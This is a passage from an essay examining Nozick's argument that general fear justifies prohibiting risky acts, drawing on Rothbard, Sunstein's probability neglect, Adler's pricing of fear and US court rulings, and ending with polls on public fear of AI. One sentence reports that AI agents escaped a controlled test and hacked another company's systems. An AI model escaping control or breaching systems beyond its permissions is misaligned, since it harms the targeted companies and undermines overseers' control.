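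Rothbard also asks whether the independents may prohibit the dominant agency's risky activities in return. He quotes the anarchist writer Roy Childs, who wrote his own reply to Nozick, *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (Childs 1977). Childs asks what would check the power of an agency that is the only judge of its own procedures. Because careful prosecution is expensive, he expects the agency to become less careful once it has no competitors. Rothbard adds that, judging by history, state tyranny is a far greater risk than one or two unreliable competitors.

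Both passages are about the risk of having a state, but the difficulty they raise also applies to the argument from fear. Someone may fear the agency's police as much as its clients fear the independents. If fear entitles the clients to protection, it is hard to see why it would not entitle that person to protection too.

Nozick answers this only in part. In a passage Warren quotes, Nozick says that the agency claims no monopoly and that its position is unique "by virtue of its power". An independent may think the agency's procedures just as dangerous, but he is too weak to forbid them. The agency's offer of protection compensates him for the prohibition, but it doesn't compensate anybody for being afraid of the agency.

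The argument from fear makes this a serious gap. Punishing an innocent person crosses his boundary, and most people would dread being imprisoned for something they had not done, even if they were certain to be fully compensated on release. Wrongful punishment is therefore a public wrong in Nozick's sense. Any enforcement system that makes mistakes will cause some of this fear, including among people it never arrests. Nozick cannot forbid every such system, so he has to argue that people would be less afraid under one dominant agency than among many independents.

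According to Rothbard, Childs denied that anyone could measure such a risk, let alone the fear, because both are purely subjective. Rothbard makes an exception for things like lotteries and roulette, where the same chance event repeats many times. Nozick acknowledges part of the difficulty when he asks how one would measure "how jumpy people generally are" if their apprehension showed only as heightened tension. But the claim about risk is too strong. Rothbard himself recommends insurance for dealing with risk, and insurers have to estimate the chances of burglaries and car crashes, which are not much like spins of a roulette wheel.

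A defender of Nozick could also look to economics. In *La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo*, a reply to Childs, Cofone (2013) treats security as the archetypal public good, meaning roughly something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. A resident is safer from assault on a patrolled street, for example, even if only her neighbours paid for the patrol. This helps to explain why private agencies might provide too little security, but it does not show that they may force an unwilling independent to give up his own arrangements.

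None of Rothbard's examples follows from the argument about assault. A man who drinks at home doesn't cross anyone's boundary, and nor does a boy who is fifteen. Someone who breaks another person's arm without consent does cross a boundary, and Rothbard agrees that people may use force to stop him. His objection applies when Nozick moves from acts that cross a boundary to acts that might cross one.

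Nozick's principle is narrower than Rothbard suggests. As Rabinowitz states it, people may prohibit a risky act only if the risk is large enough to make others fear becoming its victims, and they must compensate anyone the prohibition disadvantages. For example, if they stop an epileptic from driving, they might have to pay for taxis. This requirement makes Rothbard's detention camps very expensive, but it doesn't rule them out for a state that is rich enough and can offer something that makes up for the lost years. The rich man who wanted to pay for everyone's fear posed the same problem.

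Warren, a Stanford philosopher whose article appeared in May 2026, thinks Rothbard's objection succeeds. He first considers the best reply he can find for Nozick, which is that everybody acts on probabilities. A man who points a gun has not yet crossed anyone's boundary, and the people who stop him cannot be sure the gun is loaded. If so, Nozick and Rothbard would disagree only about how much risk people have to put up with.

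Warren rejects this for two reasons. First, Nozick lets the agency prohibit procedures it merely lacks information about, as well as those it knows to be dangerous. Second, Warren sees a difference in kind between an armed robber trying to get into someone's home and a group of known robbers meeting for pizza, though both may make a robbery more likely. He would permit force against aggressive actions, but he refuses to define them by a threshold of probability.

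Warren admits in a note that his approach would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. This is a large exception, because few people think the police should wait until a drunk driver hits someone, even though she is not attacking anybody. Warren's rule looks too narrow for such cases, but a rule that allowed force against whatever people fear would be far too broad. Nozick does not resolve the problem either, since he says he is not completely comfortable using a principle of compensation whose details he has not worked out.

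Warren traces the problem to an exception Nozick allows to rights. Many natural-rights theorists think that crossing a boundary without consent is wrong, with at most a few exceptions: when the person is unable to consent, when a moral catastrophe is imminent, or when the crossing prevents another crossing. Warren accepts some version of the exception for catastrophe but doubts the others. Nozick goes further and lets the agency cross boundaries because of risk, provided it offers compensation. Warren thinks no principle can keep this exception as narrow as Nozick wants. He suggests that Nozick came to see the problem, since in *The Examined Life* (1989) Nozick called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate".

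This is a strong objection to Nozick's defence of the state. It has less force against the argument about assault, because prohibiting assault requires no exception to anyone's rights, unless attackers have a right to assault people and pay compensation.

### Fear as a wrong and fear as a reason

Most residents of the town that permits assault live in fear but are never attacked, and it is not obvious that anyone has violated their rights. Rothbard borrows from Williamson Evers the idea of a "proper assumption of risk", that each person bears the risks to his own body and property. A person may buy insurance or take other precautions, but he may not force other people to make him safer. On this view, a frightened resident is unlucky, but her fear does not entitle her to anything.

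Nozick's own argument makes it hard for him to reply that frightening someone is itself a wrong, because he says that the man who eventually commits an assault did not cause the general fear. Nor can the frightened person blame whoever enacted the permission to assault, since in a state of nature nobody enacted one. A right not to be frightened would also prohibit many harmless things that Nozick wants to allow.

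A more promising approach is to treat the fear as a reason to forbid something that is already wrong. Someone who breaks a man's arm without his consent has crossed a boundary, and the victim has a claim against him whether or not the neighbours are afraid. Their fear bears on whether the attacker should face a penalty as well as compensate the victim. The neighbours do not need a right against fear for this. A police force may send more patrols to a street because its residents are frightened, even if nobody violated their rights by frightening them. Nozick's wording in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* supports this reading. He says that punishment would not be illegitimate for "feared wrongful acts", and he seems to mean acts that are wrongful as well as feared.

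Rabinowitz similarly distinguishes having a right to punish from having a reason to use it. In a state of nature, he says, other people may punish B for beating the sleeper only if A may. Once they have that right, fear explains why they might want to use it even though A has forgiven B. In the rope case, if Sam may punish John for taking the rope, so may everybody else, but they feel no threat from John and might boycott Sam's business if Sam tried to punish him. Rabinowitz thinks fear would also affect which contracts people made. Many might join a society whose members let one another cross boundaries in emergencies, but hardly anyone would agree to let other people assault them for compensation.

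A reason to use a right does not help someone who lacks that right. Roark accepts that a man may use force to stop someone from breaking his arm, and to collect restitution afterwards, but he doubts that anybody has a right to punish. He thinks that if someone assaults a Buddhist monk who asks for no restitution, nobody may use force against the attacker afterwards. On his view, the monk's neighbours would have no right to fine the attacker even if they were terrified.

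The argument from fear therefore needs a further premise that a person who knowingly crosses someone's boundary without consent may owe more than compensation. Nozick accepts such a premise, since he thinks that people in a state of nature may punish those who violate rights. He also discusses a retributive theory of punishment, on which wrongdoers get what they deserve. This partly answers the worry about utilitarianism. Fear can be a reason to have a penalty, but if the amount depends on what the wrongdoer deserves, the authorities are not entitled to raise it just because people are more afraid.

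Fear also cannot determine where people's boundaries lie. Rabinowitz imagines a society that has adopted the rule of mutual aid, in which one man announces that nobody may touch his property without his consent, even to save a life. His neighbours are now slightly more likely to drown for lack of a rope. Some of them may be afraid, and others may worry about similar announcements they have not heard. By Nozick's reasoning, the society seems to have grounds to forbid the announcement.

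Nozick would answer that refusing to lend a rope crosses nobody's boundary, so the question of prohibiting it does not arise. Rabinowitz replies that this assumes a drowning person has no right to the rope, which is the point in dispute. The problem hardly matters for assault, because everyone in the debate agrees that assault crosses a boundary. When people disagree about whether an act crosses a boundary, they have to settle the question of rights on other grounds before they can appeal to fear.

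The version of the argument that survives applies to acts that cross people's boundaries without their consent and that they would dread even if they were certain to be fully compensated. The fear of people who never suffer such an act is a reason for a public rule that adds a penalty to the compensation. Nozick can use this argument only if he gives up the independence principle and lets the effects of general rules count. Extending it to acts that only might cross a boundary requires a further principle about how likely and how serious the harm must be. Rabinowitz's proposal could include such a principle in its limit on the risk that anyone may have to bear, but he leaves others to specify the level.

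## Which fears can count as a reason to prohibit

If fear is a reason to penalise boundary crossings, it matters which fears qualify. People dread assault, but some also dread flying, sharks, or neighbours whose religion they dislike. Nozick raises the problem in three places and does not resolve it. He asks whether people would still fear certain acts if they had grown up differently, and whether some fears are too irrational for policy to cater to. In a footnote, he asks whether someone who exposes others to a risk could give them tranquillisers instead of compensating them for their fear.

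These questions suggest four conditions a fear might have to meet: it is widespread, proportionate to the evidence, hard to remove without a ban, and not manufactured by the people who want the ban. The condition about evidence matters most, but a careless version of it would also exclude the fear in Nozick's own example of the broken arm.

### How many people must be afraid

Nozick's argument is about general fear, so one person's dread is not enough to justify a prohibition. Suppose a man with a severe phobia cannot bear anyone brushing against him on the bus. A passenger who does so without his consent slightly crosses his boundary, and the promise of compensation would not calm him. People who know him have good reason to leave him some room, but his fear is a poor reason to fine everybody who bumps into somebody, since that would burden every passenger in town to relieve one.

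A fear can be general even if most of the population does not share it. Suppose a gang in a town of 1,000 people attacks only immigrants from one country, of whom there are ten. All ten are afraid, while the other 990 residents have no reason to be. If the test were the share of the whole town that felt afraid, smaller minorities would have weaker claims to protection. A better test is the share of potential victims who are afraid.

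The size of the loss still depends on how many people are affected. In *Probability Neglect*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) makes this point about physical risk. He calculates that an annual risk of death of one in 100,000 would be expected to kill far fewer than one person a year in a group of 100, but 2,000 people a year in a population of 200 million. He also cites evidence that individuals and regulators tend to overlook the size of the affected population, especially when their emotions are strong.

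Widespread fear does not show that people are in danger. In the summer of 2001, American news media reported so many shark attacks that journalists called it "the summer of the shark". Sunstein found 940 references to shark attacks in a news database for a single month, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. According to a *Time* cover story, a person was about 30 times as likely to be struck by lightning as to be attacked by a shark. There was still a public outcry, and officials eventually adopted new regulations.

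### Fear and the evidence

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency, when their emotions are strong, to concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. He distinguishes this from the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event to be likely if they can easily recall examples of it. A swimmer who has just read about three shark attacks may overestimate the risk, and better information might help. With probability neglect, a swimmer may stay out of the water despite already knowing that the risk is tiny.

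He thinks some caution is justified. A person who dislikes risk might reasonably pay $100 to eliminate a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. But she is making a mistake if she would also pay $100 to eliminate a one-in-100,000 chance of the same loss.

*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser 2011) reports two experiments in which people responded in roughly this way. In one, participants said how much they would pay to eliminate a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the cancer vividly, participants offered no more to eliminate a risk ten times as large. In the other, people said how much money they would want to accept a painful but harmless electric shock, and they asked for no more when the shock was certain than when its probability was 1%.

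The second experiment resembles Nozick's story of the broken arm, since participants say what payment would make them accept a possible injury. Their answers are a problem for his suggestion that a rich man who wants to commit assaults might have to pay market compensation. Suppose 1,000 residents would each ask $2,000 to have an arm broken for certain and, like the participants, would ask just as much for a one-in-100 chance of it. Together they would demand $2 million for a permission that led to ten broken arms. Nozick thinks prior negotiation is the only accurate way to find the price, but much of this price would come from the residents neglecting the odds.

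Probability neglect also resembles Nozick's point that fear focuses on the injury and not on the whole package of injury and payment. Let *p* be the probability that a person suffers an act, *h* the harm it does her before any payment, and *c* the compensation, all valued in dollars by her own standards. With full compensation, *c* is at least as large as *h*. If she judged the package as a whole, she would look at

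*p* × (*c* − *h*),

which is never negative, and she would have nothing to fear. Nozick thinks she will be afraid regardless. If her fear is still sensitive to the odds, it rises and falls with *p* × *h*. In cases of severe probability neglect, it depends almost entirely on *h*.

Nozick's argument would fail if a fear counted as irrational whenever it did not match the person's view of the injury and the compensation taken together, because the fear of a fully compensated assault is irrational in that sense. A defender of Nozick needs a narrower definition that compares the fear only with the probability and severity of the injury.

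In the town with ten assaults a year, each resident has a one-in-100 chance of an injury worth $2,000, so her expected loss from injury is $20. She would pay $50 to be rid of her fear. Her fear may still be proportionate, because a month of jumping at noises is unpleasant whether or not anyone attacks her. It would be more suspect if she would still pay $50 under the scheme with one licence every ten years, when her risk is only one in 10,000. The arsenic experiment suggests that she might if newspapers kept printing pictures of broken arms.

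There is a reasonable defence for excusing people who ignore the compensation but not people who ignore the odds. A broken arm hurts just as much with $2,000 in the bank, whereas a low probability makes the injury less likely to happen. The defence is incomplete, because a person who refuses to fly while admitting that the risk is minute has an excessive fear but has made no factual mistake either.

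A fear also isn't excessive merely because it is out of proportion to the number of expected deaths. Some psychologists argue that ordinary people have a "rival rationality", which takes account of whether a risk is unfairly distributed, hard to control or especially painful. Sunstein accepts some of this and thinks governments should make a special effort to reduce risks concentrated among the poor. But he doubts that different values explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public, and attributes much of it to probability neglect. Someone who fears an assault more than an equally likely fall may well be responding to a real difference, since an assault also involves contempt, which makes *h* larger without distorting *p*.

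The condition is harder to apply when nobody knows the probability. Sunstein follows the economist Frank Knight in distinguishing risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Sunstein thinks that under uncertainty it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. When someone sent anthrax through the American mail in October 2001, very few people became ill, and he considers the public's fear out of proportion to the danger. But he thinks it was right to take precautions, because the authorities faced an unknown probability of a major health problem. In such a case, neither critics nor the people who are afraid can show whether the fear is proportionate.

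Whether the evidence justifies a fear also depends on which acts are considered. Nozick observes that a single risky act may be too unlikely to harm anyone to cause fear, while many such acts by different people may frighten everybody. Removing any one of them would hardly reduce the fear, so nobody in particular seems responsible for it. If 10,000 people each do something with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a given resident, her total risk is about one in 100. Her fear is excessive as a response to any one of these acts but not to all 10,000. Nozick thinks that such fear is a reason to prohibit the whole collection of acts, but that banning each one would be needlessly strict because people could safely do some of them.

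### Removing the fear instead of the act

Nozick concedes that people raised among frequent assaults might learn to tolerate them. This raises the question of whether a fear should count as a reason to prohibit something if people could have grown up without that fear.

If a fear didn't count because a different upbringing would have prevented it, hardly any fear would count, since upbringing affects nearly everything adults fear. People who are afraid now can't be raised again, so their fear can still be a good reason to protect them, even if it comes only from how they were raised. Similarly, a person who speaks only Portuguese needs an interpreter even though she could have grown up speaking Danish.

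It is more useful to ask what harm would remain if the fear were gone. A child who learns not to fear harmless spiders loses nothing, but one who learns not to fear assault because assaults happen every week is just as likely to have her arm broken. Nozick's argument would no longer apply to her because she is calm, but her calm would hardly be an achievement of her upbringing.

Time can have a similar effect on adults. Sunstein notes that fear sometimes fades as people gain experience of an activity and come to think it safe, and that regulation can prevent this. A ban might therefore preserve the fear that people cite to justify it. That is a drawback if the activity is harmless, but if it is dangerous, waiting for people to get used to it removes a useful warning without reducing the danger.

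Nozick raises the tranquilliser question when he considers making people who create a risk compensate everyone exposed to it, perhaps because the risk frightens them. He asks whether the person creating the risk could supply tranquillisers instead, or whether those at risk should have to tranquillise themselves, with their fear being their own affair if they don't. He does not answer, but refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who had argued in 1960 that preventing harm to one side in such conflicts harms the other. Stopping a factory's smoke, for example, protects its neighbours at the factory's expense, so it matters which of them can avoid the loss more cheaply.

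Nozick's remarks about the flooded cellar suggest how he might have answered. A neighbour who could have carried the furniture upstairs but didn't is compensated only for what a prudent victim would have lost. Suppose a harmless $5 pill would remove a resident's $50 worth of fear. By the same reasoning, a prudent resident would take the pill, so the fear of the 990 people who escape assault would count as $4,950 instead of $49,500.

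But the analogy is weak. Moving the furniture saves it from the water, whereas the pill leaves the resident just as exposed to assault. She may even be in more danger, because without fear she might stop locking her door and avoiding dark streets. It also asks a lot of people to medicate themselves so that others can hit them without guilt. Giving them the pill without their consent would be another boundary crossing. The proposal looks better when the fear is groundless, since a nervous passenger who takes a sedative before a flight gives up no protection.

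Doctors and therapists already treat such fears. According to the blog post *Exposure Therapy*, many people still feel extremely afraid after they accept the facts, and psychologists treat severe anxiety with exposure therapy, in which a patient gradually faces the thing that frightens him. This makes sense for a fear of lifts, but nobody would prescribe repeated assaults to cure a fear of assault. Nozick's imaginary society would be doing something close to that to its children.

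Information is less intrusive and cheaper than therapy, but it can fail to reassure people. Residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built near an abandoned chemical dump, feared that the waste was making them ill. Sunstein reports that the health department published controlled studies showing little evidence of harm, but the numbers seemed to make residents more afraid. One mother read them, burst into tears and asked whether she was going to die. Sunstein thinks governments can raise fear much more easily than they can lower it, and he knows of no evidence that any particular method of reassurance works. His best suggestion is to change the subject and let time pass.

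So a fear can still count as a reason to prohibit even if there is another way to remove it. The alternative disqualifies the fear only if it works without unreasonable expense or effort and does not leave people exposed to the same injury. Fear of a real risk of assault therefore counts, because counselling would not make the streets safer. A fear of flying often does not count, though it can for some people.

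### Fear spread on purpose

People who want a ban have a motive to frighten others. American environmental groups campaigned to make government agencies discuss the worst case in their environmental studies. In one dispute, over a development plan in Washington State, the worst case was the devastation of a mule deer herd. Sunstein considers the groups' strategy entirely rational, because a vivid worst case attracts attention even if it is very unlikely. The Reagan administration dropped the requirement, perhaps because it thought the public was too likely to overreact, and the Supreme Court upheld the change.

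A court or legislature might disregard any fear that campaigners had deliberately produced, so that they could not create the grounds for a ban simply by scaring people. The campaigners would then lose an argument, but the people they frightened would still be afraid. This differs from refusing extra compensation to a careless neighbour who left his furniture in the cellar, because he bears that loss himself.

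The source of a fear does not settle whether it is justified. Governments use alarming images to discourage smoking and reckless driving. Sunstein sees no objection in principle when the risks are serious and the government is democratically accountable, and he points out that those who want people to take risks use similar techniques. But he objects to provoking alarm over minuscule risks. That objection applies the condition about evidence to the people who spread the fear. If a campaign is accurate, the fear it causes can count as a reason to prohibit, even if the campaigners hoped for a ban all along.

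Deliberate reassurance deserves the same scrutiny as deliberately provoked fear. If a cigarette company persuades smokers not to worry, their calm is no more natural than the alarm a health campaign produces. A rule that discounted only the provoked fear would favour whoever profits from the activity.

The motives of those who spread a fear matter when evidence is scarce. If nobody can estimate the probability of the danger, the public may have little information except what interested parties tell it, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a group that gains from a ban on its competitors. This suspicion is a reason to look harder for evidence from other sources, but it doesn't prove that the danger is invented.

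Sometimes the person who threatens the act also produces the fear. Sunstein says in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that terrorists show a working knowledge of probability neglect, since they can cause fear far greater than the expected harm. Nobody would let a bomber off because he had frightened people on purpose. The condition must therefore exclude only fear produced by those who want the ban, rather than all manufactured fear.

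### A majority's fear of a minority

Suppose ten members of a harmless religious sect move to a town of 1,000, and 900 of their neighbours are terrified of them. Their fear is sincere, and nobody has organised a campaign to stir it up. Public meetings at which the sect explains its beliefs increase it. Only the condition about evidence counts against this fear.

Nozick can also reply that living in a town crosses nobody's boundary, so the question of banning it does not arise. But people can fear an act that does cross a boundary. Suppose the neighbours believe that a sect member's touch pollutes them. A member who brushes against another passenger on a crowded bus without consent crosses that passenger's boundary, however slightly. The neighbours would dread this even if they were certain of full compensation, which makes it a public wrong in Nozick's sense. His argument then seems to support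 a special penalty for sect members who touch other people.

The condition about evidence has to rule this out. An estimate of probability alone is not enough, because the touch may be quite likely and the neighbours' disgust when it happens is real. Nozick says that people may fear humiliation and disgrace as well as pain. But the neighbours' belief that the touch pollutes them is false, and without it they would not be disgusted. The condition should therefore cover beliefs about what an act does to people as well as how often it happens. If a fear depends on a false belief about the injury, it should not count as a reason to punish anyone.

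Requiring evidence for a fear does not protect every minority, because some groups do commit more crimes than others, and a fear of their members may have a statistical basis. In Rothbard's example of the teenage boys, the requirement of a boundary crossing protects an innocent boy even if accurate statistics do not. That requirement does not protect the sect on the bus, so Nozick's argument needs the evidence requirement as well.

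### Whether unfounded fear is still a cost

Even if the government should not punish people because of an unfounded fear, it need not ignore the fear. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein 2001), a draft review of the psychology of risk, concludes that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence instead. Sunstein was more accommodating a year later in *Probability Neglect*. He describes a technocrat, who would respond to risks only to the extent that they are real, and a populist, who would respond to public concern simply because it exists, and he thinks both positions are far too simple.

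Sunstein argues that fear is a loss to those who feel it, whatever its basis. If someone's fear of flying would make a flight miserable and she cannot get rid of it, staying at home may be rational even though the fear is irrational. Sunstein applies this to a town whose residents fear arsenic in their water when the risk is infinitesimal. He thinks the government should reduce the risk to zero if it could do so cheaply and people could see that it had. Widespread fear can do further damage, for instance to airlines when people stop flying.

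He would still start with a presumption against responding to groundless fear. The government should inform and educate people first, and take low-cost measures if that does not work. How far it should go depends on how frightened people are and how much the measures cost. He adds that regulation may itself increase fear, since a compulsory label on genetically modified food suggests there is something to worry about. In 2002 he thought nobody had seriously tackled how to put a price on fear, and he suggested using the intensity of public concern as a rough guide in the meantime.

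Matthew Adler, another American legal scholar, took up that problem in *Fear Assessment* (2004). He proposes that regulators treat fear as they already treat headaches, coughs and other minor ailments in cost-benefit analysis. They would predict how many days of fear a regulation would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price for a "fear-day". Interviewers would find the price by contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay for something with no market price.

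Suppose each of the 990 residents who escape assault has 25 fear-days a year, and the price is $2. Each resident's fear then costs $50 a year, as before. If outlawing assault reduces it to 20 fear-days each, the town saves

990 × 5 × $2 = $9,900

a year, which goes on the benefit side of the account along with the injuries that the law prevents.

Pricing the fear itself has an advantage over asking people what they would pay to avoid a risk. People can say how unpleasant a day of fear is without having any view about the odds, so probability neglect need not distort the price. But it can still increase the number of days they are afraid. If newspapers print shark stories for a month, swimmers will be afraid on more days even though the sea is no more dangerous.

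Adler's and Sunstein's proposals differ most on unfounded fear. Adler would put the same price on a day of fear whether or not it is justified, just as a headache counts whether or not the sufferer brought it on himself. Sunstein agrees that the loss is real, but he wants the government to presume against acting on it and to try information first. The two approaches will often lead to the same policy, because if a leaflet would remove the fear for less than a ban would, a cost-benefit analysis also favours the leaflet. They are more likely to diverge when reassurance fails and only an expensive measure would calm people. If enough people are afraid, Adler's approach may then favour the measure, whereas Sunstein's presumption makes it harder, though not impossible, to justify.

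The sect shows the danger of relying on the sum alone. If 900 neighbours each have 100 fear-days a year, valued at $2 each, their fear costs $180,000. If moving away would cost the ten members $10,000 each, or $100,000 in total, expelling them appears to be worth $80,000. A cost-benefit analysis needs a rule from outside the calculation to avoid this result.

Sunstein would not count losses that come from prejudice, though he notes that people who like to discriminate by race or sex suffer a genuine loss when the law stops them. He would count irrational fear because it is not "invidious or vicious" in the way that a taste for discrimination is. But fear of a sect could be both irrational and prejudiced, and his distinction does not settle whether to count it.

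Sunstein acknowledges that a regulation meant only to calm people helps the irrationally afraid at the expense of everyone else, but this troubles him only if it encourages people to be afraid. Nozick would find it more troubling, because he denies that anyone is a resource for others. If taxpayers buy a water filter to reassure a nervous town, each of them loses a few dollars, while a man imprisoned to reassure the same town loses far more. One can therefore consistently hold that unfounded fear can justify street lights, leaflets and filters but never a penalty.

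### Fear in American courts

American courts have had to decide whether fear matters when the government permits or forbids a dangerous activity. In March 1979 an accident badly damaged one of the two nuclear reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The other was shut down for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered its owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut until the commission could determine whether it was safe. When the commission considered letting the reactor restart, it decided not to examine psychological stress. People Against Nuclear Energy challenged that decision.

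The organisation won in the federal appeals court. According to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s summary, *People Against Nuclear Energy v. NRC* (1982), the judges held that the National Environmental Policy Act required the commission to consider harm to residents' psychological health. They thought psychological health was entitled to the same recognition under the Act as any other aspect of human health. Adler's comparison of fear with headaches rests on a similar idea.

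The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). According to LexPlug's student guide to the case, the Court held that the Act covers an effect only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. Psychological harm from the perception of a risk does not meet this test, so the commission did not have to consider it.

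The residents' fear meets the four conditions about as well as any real fear could. It was widespread, and it was a response to a serious accident at a reactor of the same company on the same site, not to something campaigners had invented. Basic information would not have been enough to reassure people who lived next door. If even this fear could be left out of the decision, the ruling might look like strong evidence against Nozick.

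However, the Court decided only what the Act required the commission to consider. It did not decide whether the fear was a real loss or whether Congress could forbid a restart because of it. The Court's requirement of a physical change before psychological harm could count is also somewhat like Nozick's requirement of a boundary crossing before fear can count. A reactor that restarts and runs safely crosses nobody's boundary, unless exposing people to the risk is itself a crossing, which Nozick leaves unsettled.

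A 1980 Supreme Court ruling also resembles the condition about evidence. In defending a rule, the federal agency for workplace safety had argued that it could regulate any substance it found to cause cancer. Sunstein reports that the Court rejected this argument and required the agency to show a significant risk. The justices suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would be too small to justify regulation, but that one in 1,000 might well be enough. Sunstein reads the decision as an attempt to make sure that agencies respond to something other than fear of the outcome.

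In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down a ban on asbestos products partly because it would save so few lives for the money. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over thirteen years and cost between $128 million and $277 million. Sunstein approves of the court's demand for numbers but adds that fear is also a harm, and that counting it could in principle justify a ban. The pipe ban would have to prevent a great deal of fear. If each life were worth $10 million, saving three lives would justify $30 million of the lowest cost estimate, and reducing fear would have to justify the other $98 million. If preventing a day of fear for one person were worth $2, the ban would have to prevent 49 million such days, or nearly four days a year for each of a million people.

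None of these cases concerned damages for fear. If courts are also reluctant to award those, what this means for Nozick depends on their reasons. A judge might refuse because too many people could claim, because nobody can check how afraid they were, or because jurors would award too much. Sunstein expects lawyers could easily persuade juries to give large awards for unlikely but emotionally gripping harms. A refusal on these practical grounds supports Nozick's premise that fear goes uncompensated, since the judge accepts that people have suffered a loss but awards them nothing. If the judge instead thinks that fear is not the kind of loss the law should protect people from, her reason also counts against prohibiting an act because it causes fear.

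Even practical reluctance supports only part of Nozick's case, since he also holds that there is nobody to charge for general fear. At Three Mile Island, residents knew which company owned the reactor, so it was the obvious one to charge. A legislature could have made the company pay everyone within ten miles a fixed sum for each year the reactor ran, without requiring proof of how afraid they were. If people go uncompensated for fear only because the law has not provided for payment, changing the law is an alternative to a ban.

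## What people fear about AI, and how much

Public fear of artificial intelligence is less definite than the fear of residents near Three Mile Island, who feared one reactor and knew which company owned it. Some people expect AI to take their jobs, some worry about faked videos, and some think it could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or harm on a similar scale. Several American polls on these fears date from September 2026, after OpenAI revealed over the summer that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems.

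The polls leave little doubt that many people are concerned about AI, but it is much less clear how many are afraid in the way Nozick's argument requires.

### Belief, worry and fear

People can believe that AI is dangerous, and worry about it when asked, without living in fear of it. A smoker may likewise accept that cigarettes could kill him and tell his doctor that this worries him, but still sleep soundly.

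The jumpy acquaintance in Nozick's story of the broken arm believes he is in danger, and would presumably tell a pollster he was worried. But the argument from fear is about losses like his month without peace of mind. A worry that lasts only as long as a survey question does hardly any harm, and a belief may do none unless it leads people to give up their plans, which Rabinowitz counted among the losses that nobody compensates.

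News reports often treat belief in a risk as fear of it. In September 2026 the London research firm Public First asked Americans, on behalf of the news organisation Politico, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) reported the results on the website Futurism in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The respondents were judging the size of a risk, and someone can call a risk significant without being terrified of it.

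A Russian poll by Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults between 3 and 6 November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% considered them definitely justified and another 41% rather justified. Respondents judged whether the fear was reasonable without saying whether they felt it themselves, so the poll does not establish the newspaper's conclusion that most Russians are afraid of losing control of AI.

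### How many people think AI could end humanity

The Politico poll surveyed 2,064 Americans online between 13 and 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. So 63% thought the risk was at least moderate, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded up to about two-thirds.

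The poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with 12,407 respondents in all. Blaze Media reports that 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development. 72news.ru appears to give the same result, as 47.7%, but describes it as the share who see such dangers. If so, the figures of 50.8% for Britain and 48.3% for France also measure support for a pause, not how many people there expect a catastrophe.

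Fewer people say that extinction is likely. The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and about a quarter said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In an earlier survey by the pollster YouGov, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. But 25% said the same of an alien invasion, so some respondents were probably using "somewhat likely" very loosely.

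None of these answers gives a probability. Someone who sees a "moderate risk" might mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000. Experts sometimes give a number. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Without numbers from the public, it is hard to tell whether people's fear is out of proportion to their own estimate of the danger, let alone to the evidence.

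### How many say they are worried

The share of people who say they are worried also depends heavily on the question. In late September 2026, 73% of Americans polled for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

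Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) had asked 1,099 adult citizens a similar question: how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Only 45% were concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat).

It would be a mistake to conclude that concern rose by 28 points in six months. YouGov's respondents could say they were not sure, and 18% did so, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's figure to

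45 ÷ (45 + 38) ≈ 54%,

which is still about 20 points below Quinnipiac's. The wording could account for much of the rest, because it is easier to worry that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race. The events of the summer may also have had some effect, but these two polls cannot show how much.

Polls show a trend only if pollsters repeat the same question, and Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov. In 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% for what appears to be the same question, in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults. By April 2026, the figure was back up to 45%.

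This apparent stability may hide a political division. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. The figures are more than three years apart, so they do not show whether liberals became more concerned before or after the summer's security incidents.

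Other repeated questions are about AI in general:

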